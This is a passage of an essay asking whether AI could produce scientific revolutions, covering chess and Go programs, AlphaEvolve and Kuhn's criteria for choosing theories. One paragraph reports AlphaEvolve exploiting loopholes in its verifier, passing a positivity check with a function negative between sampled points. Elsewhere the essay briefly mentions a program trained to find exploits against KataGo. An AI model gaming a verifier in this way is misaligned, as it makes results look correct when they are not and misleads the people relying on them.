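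Some simultaneous discoveries were also less alike than a list of them suggests. Kuhn pointed out that his four pioneers of energy conservation had not all said the same thing, and that people saw a single discovery only afterwards. Priestley and Lavoisier collected the same gas, but only Lavoisier built a new chemistry on it. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that most breakthroughs don't need one particular person, but it can't rule out that a few do. General relativity is the usual candidate. Hilbert was close to the equations in November 1915, but he started working on them after Einstein lectured about the problem in Göttingen that summer.

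### Did Einstein need less evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to explain even this case as a difference of degree. *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) begins with a well-known story in which someone asked Einstein what he would have done if the 1919 eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity. Einstein answered that he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that this apparent arrogance may have been justified, because Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence in order to think of the theory at all.

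His argument uses the bit, the amount of evidence that doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Suppose 100 million possible theories are equally likely at first. Raising the right one to an even chance takes about 27 bits, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. Another 10 bits bring the odds to about 1,000 to 1. So most of the evidence is needed to single out the right theory, and comparatively little to confirm it with a final test. If Einstein had good reasons for singling out general relativity, he had most of the evidence he needed before astronomers photographed an eclipse to test it.

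*Einstein's Speed* (2008) argues that this evidence came from facts that other physicists knew but did not use. Yudkowsky says Einstein was able to use them because he reasoned about what any law of nature should be like, as he did with the equivalence principle. On this account, Einstein used evidence more efficiently than his colleagues, and Yudkowsky thinks an ideal reasoner would have needed even less of it. Einstein's use of the long-known fact that all bodies fall at the same rate fits this account.

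The weak point is the list of 100 million theories. Nobody had such a list, and a physicist drawing one up in 1907 would not have included general relativity, because it needed mathematics that few physicists knew. The calculation starts after someone has decided what counts as a possible theory, just as BACON started after someone had chosen the columns.

Einstein's confidence is also poor evidence of how much he knew. In March 1914 he wrote to Besso that he no longer doubted his theory of gravity, whether or not the coming eclipse confirmed it. That theory, the *Entwurf*, was wrong. It predicted that the sun bends starlight by about half the true amount, so good photographs of the eclipse that August might have shown him his mistake. But the First World War broke out, and the Russians interned the German astronomers who had gone to Crimea to photograph the eclipse.

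## What did it take for machines to master chess and Go?

If the normal scientist is like a chess player, as Kuhn wrote, then a program that beats the world champion is still only solving puzzles, because its moves never test the rules. But many people wrongly thought that even beating the champion would take insight or general intelligence. People who expect AI to make scientific revolutions often cite that mistake to support their view.

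### Two failed forecasts

Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he later admitted that he had expected programs to succeed by examining only selected moves, and had not foreseen how well sheer speed would make them play.

Douglas Hofstadter, one of the critics who objected that BACON's programmers had chosen its data, made the opposite mistake. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. He thought any program that good would be generally intelligent and as moody as a person, and might turn down a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." At the time he considered chess a creative pursuit, like composing music.

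In February 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov recovered and won the match 4–2, but that one game changed Hofstadter's view of chess. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, because a machine can play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. He still believed that music and literature were different. He also lost interest in such victories, and in a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said that Deep Blue's good chess revealed nothing about how people play. By 2023, language models had shaken him much more than chess programs had, and he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

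Hofstadter had made a definite claim about what chess requires, and in 1996 he dropped it when the evidence contradicted it, so it would be unfair to accuse him of moving the goalposts. But he had thought about minds for decades and still misjudged chess, which is a reason to trust similar judgements about music or physics less.

Davis, a computer scientist, agreed in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had disproved the forecast, but he defended the idea behind it. Deep Blue could not answer the simplest questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Hofstadter's book was largely about the ability to step outside a task and think about it, and Davis thought Kasparov had used this ability in 1996 to find and exploit the computer's weaknesses. Davis accepted that later programs might become too strong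 for this to work in chess, but he thought a reasoner with the ability would always be far more creative than one without it.

People can still sometimes beat much stronger programs by exploiting a weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program, KataGo, by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, a danger the program failed to detect. He learned the tactic from another program, which researchers had trained to look for ways of beating KataGo.

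### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue looked ahead through possible moves and replies, and it gave a score to the positions it reached. The score in a program of this kind is a weighted sum:

v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Each φ measures one feature of the position, such as how many more pawns one side has or how safe its king is, and each w is the weight given to that feature. The program then works backwards from the scores to pick its next move, on the assumption that each player will always choose the move that leads to the best score for that player.

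Chess is difficult for a machine because there are so many positions to examine. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side means examining 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, according to the Washington Examiner, so this would have taken it about three hours. But a program can skip most of these positions and still choose the same move. If it already has a safe move and finds that another would lose the queen for nothing, it doesn't need to examine the opponent's other replies to the bad move. In the best case this technique, called alpha-beta search, leaves about 3 million positions, which Deep Blue could have examined in a fiftieth of a second. Its programmers used the time they saved to look further ahead.

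Deep Blue also depended on human knowledge of chess. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* describes how, after losing in 1996, the IBM team hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on the machine's chess knowledge. The team also rebuilt its chips, probably to make them faster and let them evaluate more features. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½. In the second game, it built up an advantage slowly and then denied Kasparov any counterplay. Its play looked so sophisticated that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly twenty years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

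Kasparov had already been misled once, in 1996. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov (1996) described Deep Blue's pawn sacrifice in the first game as "a wonderful and extremely human move". He would have considered the same sacrifice himself, trusting his instinct that White would eventually get the pawn back. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to establish that it would recover the pawn, so for the computer the move was not a real sacrifice.

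### How AlphaGo learned

This method did not work for Go. A Go player can often choose among about 250 moves, and the stones are all alike, so their value depends entirely on the pattern they form. Nobody could write a good formula for that value. The AI company DeepMind solved the problem by training a neural network to evaluate positions.

Quanta Magazine (2017) reports that researchers trained the first version of AlphaGo to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had it improve through self-play, or playing against itself. Its search for moves used two networks, one that estimated which moves were promising and one that estimated who was winning. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one.

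AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules of Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a training cycle that begins with a single network. The network takes a board position and produces a probability p for each possible move, and a number v that estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Both outputs are meaningless at first because the network's initial settings are random.

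Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. At every step it follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average estimate from earlier simulations that went through the move, and U is proportional to p/(1 + N), where N is the number of times the program has tried the move. The program therefore starts with moves that the network rates highly, but U shrinks with each visit, so it goes on to try others. The share of visits that each move received after 1,600 simulations, π, is usually a better guide to good play than p. The program uses π to choose its move, and plays both sides this way until the game ends. The result, z, is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

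The program then adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the result badly, and the second is large when its move probabilities differed from those the search produced. The last term keeps the network's settings from growing too large. Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%, and rated the game as even (v = 0). If the search visited A 400 times and B 1,200 times, and the program played B and won, training moves the probabilities towards 25% and 75%, and v towards 1. A single game can be misleading, because the winner may have played badly, but the errors tend to average out over many games. In the next cycle the search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves, and training on those improves the network again.

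AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours. This is relevant to Wolf's worry about training AI to be a good student, because studying the experts produced the weaker player. AlphaGo Zero could improve by playing itself only because every game ended with a definite result.

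Search was as important as learning. The Elo rating is the usual measure of a player's strength, and a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185. When it played the move its network gave the highest probability, without search, its rating fell to 3,055.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and called the program AlphaZero. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program with a handwritten evaluation, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Critics complained that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a longer match that DeepMind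 published a year later, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6.

Nobody gave AlphaZero any advice about strategy, so the insight in its play can't be credited to grandmasters, as Deep Blue's might be to those who advised its programmers. It still wasn't the general intelligence Hofstadter had expected. The same learning method worked for three board games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Each network was therefore as narrow as Deep Blue.

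### From amateur to champion

In 1950 *Scientific American* published the first proposal for a chess computer. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) describes how machines beat novices, then masters and finally grandmasters over the next forty years. The first program to enter human tournaments, in the late 1960s, played at the level of an ordinary amateur. Another reached master strength in 1983, and in 1988 Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Machines took about thirty years to go from amateur to champion.

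Progress in Go was slow for decades and then very fast. The first programs also date from the 1960s, and around 2012 the best ones still played only at the level of strong amateurs. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later. The table gives the ratings DeepMind measured for successive versions of AlphaGo.

| Version | Learned from | Elo rating | Best-known result |
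|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games and self-play | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games and self-play | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games and self-play | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play only | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

No human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. A player with that rating could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero, although this estimate is rough because the two ratings come from different sets of opponents. The gap between a European champion and the best player in the world is large by human standards, but the programs crossed it in months and kept improving at much the same pace.

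AlphaZero passed Stockfish after only four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games, work that would have taken a single chip more than two years. The four hours also exclude the decades that people spent developing neural networks and tree search. The result is good evidence that learning can be fast once somebody has found the right method, but not of how long finding the method will take in another field.

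### Did the machines have new ideas?

The most famous candidate is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had long avoided this kind of move so far from the edge because it gives the opponent too much territory along the edge. Commentators at first took it for a mistake, but it later helped AlphaGo across a large part of the board. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that AlphaGo had calculated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

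Imitation can't account for the move, because the network that had learned from human games rated it very unlikely. AlphaGo played it because its search and its estimates of who was winning favoured it anyway. In game four, Lee played an equally unlikely move of his own, the 78th, and AlphaGo responded badly and lost.

Move 37 complicates Kuhn's comparison with chess. It obeyed the rules of Go but broke something players had treated almost as a rule. Kuhn used the word "rule" broadly enough to include an established viewpoint or a preconception, and in that sense AlphaGo broke one. AlphaGo Zero also broke with convention. During training it discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then abandoned some of them for previously unknown variations. After losing 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge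 of the truth of Go", which sounds like a description of a paradigm that has just collapsed.

The machines' new moves overturned advice about how to win at Go, but they didn't change what counts as winning. Players gave up the old advice quickly because the new moves won games. In Boden's terms, AlphaGo explored a familiar space and found regions that people had neglected. DeepMind's later program MuZero could plan its moves without a copy of the rules, because it learned to predict the relevant consequences of each move. But it was still learning a game that people had fixed, and it could not have proposed a better one.

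The programs also seem to have made human players more inventive. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They counted a move as novel if nobody in the records had played it before in the same sequence, and judged moves' quality with a superhuman program. After such programs arrived, novel moves became more common and average quality rose. *Computers and chess masters* adds that novelty also became associated with better decisions.

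Players might have copied the machines. *Hybrid social learning* reports that human moves have agreed with an AI's choices much more often since 2017, when a strong program became publicly available. A move copied from a program can be new to human play without being a human invention. A player who copies a program's moves will also score well when a similar program rates them. The rating program is so much stronger than any person that the improvement is probably real, but most of the novelty may have come from the machines.

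A natural experiment gives better evidence that access to AI caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes Korean players who could not use the new programs while they were in the army. They did not improve significantly, but players with access did. Younger players gained more than older ones, which fits Kuhn's remark that people less attached to the old ways adapt more easily, though the younger players may just have practised more with computers.

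### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to champions

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether a superhuman player has ideas that a person could learn or only a huge number of good moves. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

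AlphaZero's network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a second list, v, which gives a high value of v·z when the concept is present in the position and a low one when it is absent. To find such lists, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for the simplest v (roughly, the one with the fewest numbers different from zero) that satisfied

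v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the chosen line and z⁻ from a rejected one. This finds something that AlphaZero's preferred plans have in common without anybody having to name it first.

Most of the concepts were useless or already known. To find the useful ones, the researchers took, for each concept, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it. They trained this version on some of those positions and checked whether it improved on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept a remaining concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games could. That removed 27.1% of the rest.

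In one example, White's natural move is to develop a bishop to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward to attack a knight. Black drives it away with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to the square where the natural move would have put it, but the pawn move leaves Black's king slightly weaker. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that chess teachers warn against, and has the better position. Without the weakness near Black's king, the same sacrifice would lose.

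The grandmasters tried to solve a set of such puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

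Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The study had only four participants and no comparison group of grandmasters who studied something else for the same time, so the participants may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers also struggled to put some of the concepts into words, and the concepts were often new combinations of familiar pieces. Still, the best human players apparently learned something from AlphaZero that they could use in positions they had not seen, which is more than memorising moves. In Boden's classification these ideas are combinational or exploratory, as is a great deal of important science.

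### The argument from chess

People who cite chess in debates about AI and science seldom spell out the argument. A reasonable version is:

1. Many people believed that a machine would need insight or general intelligence to play chess or Go better than any human.
2. They believed this mainly because good human players seem to need insight and no machine had come close.
3. Machines then surpassed every human player without general intelligence, by combining search with an evaluation that people had written or the machine had learned.
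4. So the fact that people seem to need insight for a task is poor evidence that a machine needs it.
5. People believe that scientific revolutions need a special kind of thinking for similar reasons.
6. So this belief is poorly supported, and AI will be able to make revolutions.

The record of the games supports the argument as far as step 4. AlphaZero could be said to have insight, because its network immediately recognises promising positions and its search then concentrates on them. Simon described human thought in almost the same terms, as recognition combined with selective search, and Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's way of searching "arguably" more human-like. But if this counts as insight, a machine can acquire insight by practising, so objecting to the argument on these grounds doesn't support doubts that machines can have insight.

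Step 5 is only partly true. Scientists' reports of sudden flashes of insight and the rarity of great discoverers are evidence of the same weak kind. But Zahavy argues from how language models learn that they lack something Einstein used, and a computer's win at chess doesn't refute that.

If the belief that revolutions need special thinking has poor support, we should be less confident in it, but the last step is wrong to conclude that machines can do without such thinking. Counting failed forecasts won't settle this either, because forecasts have failed in both directions. People remember those who said that machines would never win at chess, but Simon, one of the people who understood the subject best, expected a win thirty years too early. Researchers of his generation also expected vision and ordinary conversation to be fairly easy for computers, and both took much longer than they had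 thought.

In chess and Go, machines did work that had seemed to need insight, and they did it by a different method. This is evidence against the view that the most admired human thinking necessarily requires a different kind of reasoning from ordinary problem solving. It has little bearing on whether breakthroughs differ from normal science in their results, because the programs changed how people play but not the games themselves. AlphaZero also relied on exact rules and an undisputed result at the end of each of millions of games, so the argument applies to scientific revolutions only if research can offer something similar.

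## Is science enough like a game for the comparison to hold?

AlphaZero could teach itself chess and Go because the rules are fixed, a program can list every legal move, each game ends with a clear score, practice requires only computing time, and results arrive quickly. Some research has most of these features, but usually where researchers already agree on the framework.

### Chess and four kinds of research

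| | Fixed rules | Known moves | Clear score | Cheap practice | Quick feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof-checked mathematics | Yes | Partly | For correctness, not importance | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithm design | Yes | Partly | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Laboratory biology | Only partly understood | No | For narrow questions | No | Hours to years |
| Fundamental physics | Unknown | No | Often not decisive | Only for calculations | Often decades |

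Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, whose software checks every step. This software is a verifier, a procedure that checks quickly and reliably whether a proposed answer is right. A program can therefore attempt a million proofs and learn which ones work without asking a mathematician. But it can't list all the useful moves, because a proof may depend on a definition that nobody has thought of. Lean also doesn't distinguish trivial theorems from great ones. Self-play doesn't transfer directly either, because a Go program always has an opponent as strong as itself, while in mathematics someone or something has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty.

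Algorithm design is similar, since a computer can run a new program and time it. The score is a little less reliable, because a program that passes every test may still fail on other inputs.

Biologists can't run experiments as quickly as an AI can play games. A laboratory running 1,000 experiments a day would need more than 13 years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. An experiment on bacteria can produce a result overnight, but a study of how mice age takes years. New techniques such as PCR also keep adding to the experiments biologists can do, whereas the rules of Go are fixed. And while there is a clear way to score whether a molecule binds to a protein, it is much harder to score whether a hypothesis explains Alzheimer's disease.

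In fundamental physics, physicists are still trying to find the rules. They can calculate what a theory implies, but they need observations to test it, and those can take decades to obtain. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them directly in 2015. Accepted theories also agree with nearly every measurement, so a new theory can't fit the data much better at first.

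### How AlphaEvolve turns research into a game

People can sometimes supply the missing features themselves. The best example is AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the user decides what to achieve and the system works out how. The user provides a starting program, which can be crude, and an evaluation function, which runs any candidate program and gives it one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

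1. It picks a program from its database and shows it to a large language model, together with other good programs and their scores.
2. The model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The database stores the result. It favours high scores but also keeps a variety of approaches, so that the search doesn't settle on one too early.

The language model can make many bad suggestions with little harm, because they get low scores. Building on earlier successes is important, since the results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues kept giving the model the original program instead of the improved ones.

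AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers multiply matrices constantly, for example when they train neural networks. The ordinary method for two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the answer. Adding first can often save multiplications. For example, ac + ad + bc + bd takes four, but the equivalent (a + b)(c + d) takes only one. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1.

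It began with a standard program for finding such methods and improved it through 15 rounds of changes. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it achieved and how often. A computer can check a proposed method exactly by expanding the algebra, so nobody had to trust the language model.

Saving one multiplication matters more in large matrices, because a program can use the method on blocks within blocks. A 1,024×1,024 matrix has five levels of 4×4 blocks, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) converts the new method into a version that needs only fractions and whole numbers. It also mentions that someone had announced a similar result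 before AlphaEvolve's, which makes DeepMind's claim to the first improvement in 56 years less secure.

Google DeepMind tried its AlphaEvolve system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. All of these problems were puzzles in Kuhn's sense, because mathematicians already knew what would count as a better answer.

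### What a verifier can't supply

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that much depended on the choice of verifier. The system sometimes exploited loopholes in the verifier. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the verifier checks only certain points, a function that is negative between them can pass.

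A score that rewards partial progress also helped. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. Counting the pairs that touch gives no credit for a near miss, so the researchers scored the distances between cylinders instead, which sped up the search. Scientific revolutions may not offer a measure that improves steadily as a theory gets closer to being correct. Einstein's *Entwurf* theory, for example, seemed to meet more of his requirements than the nearly correct approach he had abandoned for it.

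In another experiment, AlphaEvolve had to remove as many points as possible from a plane of q² points while keeping a certain geometric property. Without a hint, it removed on the order of q log q points. When the researchers added the hint that about q^(3/2) could be removed, which is far more when q is large, it immediately got much closer to that figure and eventually matched it. Kuhn said that a puzzle-solver can assume a solution exists, and here a hint about how good a solution existed helped a great deal. Nobody can give that assurance to a scientist who is trying to replace a framework.

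Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding things already within reach of current mathematics, but is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new insight. They say preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) instead describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The shorter estimate probably applies best when a problem already has a number to improve.

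Novikov and colleagues consider the need for an automatic evaluator AlphaEvolve's main limitation, since in the natural sciences only some experiments can run automatically or in a simulator. AlphaEvolve used a simulator of Google's data centres to find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, and the rule then recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. But Google had built the data centres and kept detailed records of them. Nobody has a comparable simulator of a cell, let alone of undiscovered physics.

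Human experts can take the place of an automatic verifier. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that an AI discovery in mathematics needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify it. With experts as judges, AI can work on many more problems, but experts are far slower than a computer, and during a scientific revolution they disagree with one another.

### Playing Go and inventing Go

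Even with a perfect verifier, someone would still have to choose the game. Wolf, who worries that AI companies are training good students rather than Einsteins, thinks the comparison with Go misses this. In a postscript to his essay, he calls move 37 "a straight-A student answer" to a question set by the rules of Go. He told Fortune (2025) that inventing a game as complex as Go is the bigger challenge, and that the equivalent in science is asking truly original questions.

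Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and used to design computer games, has made the same objection in interviews. He imagines asking an AI for a game that takes minutes to learn and lifetimes to master, is beautiful, and can be played in an afternoon. He said in 2025 that current systems couldn't invent a game as good as Go.

In 2007, though, Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented a decent game, Yavalath, which later went on sale. A player wins by getting four pieces in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. Ludi combined and altered the rules of existing board games, played the new games against itself, and scored them on measures such as how often they ended in a draw and how uncertain the winner remained. Browne weighted these measures by asking people which existing games they preferred. Yavalath isn't as good as Go, but it suggests that a machine can invent a game once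 somebody has a way to score how good games are.

Wolf and Hassabis are right that playing Go well is poor evidence of an ability to replace a framework. Their objection does less to rule out Nobel-level discoveries, because scientists often make those by answering a question that others have already asked, as Watson and Crick did. Even a revolution can start from a shared question. Other physicists were also trying to fit gravity into relativity when Einstein found the answer that changed the framework.

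A language model can also produce thousands of research questions. The difficulty is telling which ones deserve years of work, so answering the objection still requires finding a score.

### Kuhn's five criteria

The obvious candidate for a score is whatever scientists use to choose between theories. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a lecture he published in 1977, named five criteria. A good theory should have:

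- **Accuracy:** it agrees with existing observations.
- **Consistency:** it doesn't contradict itself or other accepted theories.
- **Scope:** it explains more than the facts it was designed to explain.
- **Simplicity:** it brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads to new phenomena, or to unnoticed connections between known ones.

Kuhn insisted that these criteria play a vital role. But he thought each was imprecise, so two scientists could apply the same one differently. He also thought the criteria often conflicted with one another. He concluded that they guide a choice without settling it, and that no algorithm could lead every reasonable scientist to the same theory.

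One of his own examples was the choice between Ptolemy's ancient system, which put the earth at the centre, and the sun-centred system Copernicus published in 1543. The scores out of ten below are rough judgements meant only to show how the choice works.

| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6 | 6 |
| Consistency | 8 | 3 |
| Scope | 6 | 6 |
| Simplicity | 4 | 7 |
| Fruitfulness | 3 | 7 |

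Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems covered the same sun, moon and planets and were about equally accurate. Either could misplace Mars by several degrees. Ptolemy's was much more consistent with accepted physics, because a moving earth contradicted the accepted explanation of how bodies fall. Ptolemy had broken one accepted principle by letting his circles turn at an uneven rate, but few people found that as troubling as a moving earth.

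Whether one theory is simpler than another depends on what one counts. Mars normally drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every two years it moves backwards for some weeks. Ptolemy gave each planet an extra circle to produce this backward motion, while Copernicus explained it by the earth overtaking Mars. But Copernicus still needed many small circles to get the details right, which left his system hardly easier to calculate with. He therefore scores higher on simplicity only if a simpler explanation counts for more than easier calculation.

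Copernicus's system also determined the order of the planets and their relative distances from the sun. It showed that planets further from the sun take longer to orbit it, a connection Kepler later turned into his third law. This counts as fruitfulness, but a score of 7 relies partly on hindsight, because nobody in 1543 could know what Kepler would do.

The total for each system is the sum of its scores multiplied by the weights, which add up to 1. The systems tie on accuracy and scope, so Copernicus wins if

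3 × (weight of simplicity) + 4 × (weight of fruitfulness) > 5 × (weight of consistency)

If all five criteria count equally, Copernicus wins 5.8 to 5.4. If consistency counts for 40% and each of the others for 15%, Ptolemy wins 6.05 to 5.1. Ptolemy also wins, 6 to 5.5, if we leave out fruitfulness because it was unknowable and weight the other four equally. An astronomer in 1543 could have chosen either system without making a mistake in logic or observation.

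In 1588 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe published a compromise in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the earth. It kept much of Copernicus's simplicity without requiring the earth to move. A machine that maximised this sort of score in 1590 might well have chosen Tycho's system, which was wrong.

### Why a revolution is hard to reward

Anyone who designs a reward for revolutionary theories has to decide in advance how much weight to give each criterion, and so takes a side in the dispute that the revolution is about. Rewarding consistency with accepted theories is a particular problem, because it penalises a new theory for contradicting the ones it is meant to replace. Leaving consistency out would be worse, since almost all theories that contradict accepted physics are wrong.

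Simplicity is hard to express as a score, even for a short program. Novikov and colleagues suggest asking a separate language model to judge it. That seems reasonable for code, but a model judging a new theory of the heavens in 1543 would have learned what counts as simple from astronomers who had nearly all studied Ptolemy.

Developers could try to estimate the weights from past choices between theories, as Browne did with people's choices between games. But there are few revolutions to learn from, and scientists' standards have changed. For example, physicists came to accept Newton's theory of gravity without an explanation of what causes the attraction.

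Kuhn called his criteria values, and the philosopher John Norton objects to the word in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*. Two people can hold opposite values without either being wrong, so the word suggests that scientists are free to choose their criteria. Norton thinks a preference for simplicity is justified only when facts about the subject support it. If he is right, how much weight each criterion deserves depends partly on evidence, and a machine could in principle work it out. But in 1543 the relevant facts included how bodies behave on a moving earth, which was itself in dispute.

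### Does a revolution need a score?

One reply to Kuhn is that observations eventually provide a score, because theories predict facts nobody has observed yet. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays between the earth and the sun, so we should never see it almost fully lit. Galileo saw it go through a full set of phases in 1610, which refuted Ptolemy's arrangement 67 years after Copernicus published his own. The score was still incomplete, because Tycho's system predicted the same phases as Copernicus's. A moving earth should also produce a small yearly shift in a star's position, but astronomers did not measure one until 1838, long after they had accepted that the earth moves.

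The philosopher Imre Lakatos made successful new predictions the main sign of a healthy research programme, but he set no deadline for them. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a deadline, scientists can't use the test to decide when to give up on a programme. Prediction is therefore a good way to judge theories in the long run, and some theories pass a test early, as general relativity did with Mercury's orbit. But a result that arrives after 67 years can't train a machine the way millions of finished games trained AlphaZero.

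Another reply is that people no longer have to choose a machine's variables, as they did for BACON. Boyuan Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, trained a neural network to predict what would happen next in videos of moving objects. They then used it to estimate how many variables each system needed. For a double pendulum, which has two hinged arms, they estimated 4.7. The correct number is four, an angle and a speed for each arm. Two of the variables the network found roughly matched the angles, but the researchers couldn't interpret the other two.

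This largely answers the complaint that someone must always choose the variables. But the network still needed a score, because it learned its variables by trying to predict the videos. Predictive accuracy wouldn't have led it from Ptolemy's system to Copernicus's, because the two predicted about equally well.

A stronger reply is that human scientists don't have a neutral score either. Copernicus, Lavoisier and Einstein all did without one, so a scientific revolution doesn't require it. Kuhn even thought it was useful for scientists to disagree about how much weight to give each criterion for judging theories. If every scientist followed the same algorithm, they would all switch to a new theory at the same moment, perhaps before anyone had developed it enough to test. Because they differ, some can work on the new theory while others defend the old one. Developers could imitate this by having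 different AI systems weigh the criteria differently.

If this reply is right, Kuhn's argument doesn't show that AI can't produce scientific revolutions. But the reply also removes the main reason to expect AI to surpass people at them as it did in Go, which was that a machine could practise against a reliable score. An AI would have to rely on judgement learned elsewhere, such as from scientists' writing or easier problems, and nobody knows how well that judgement would carry over.

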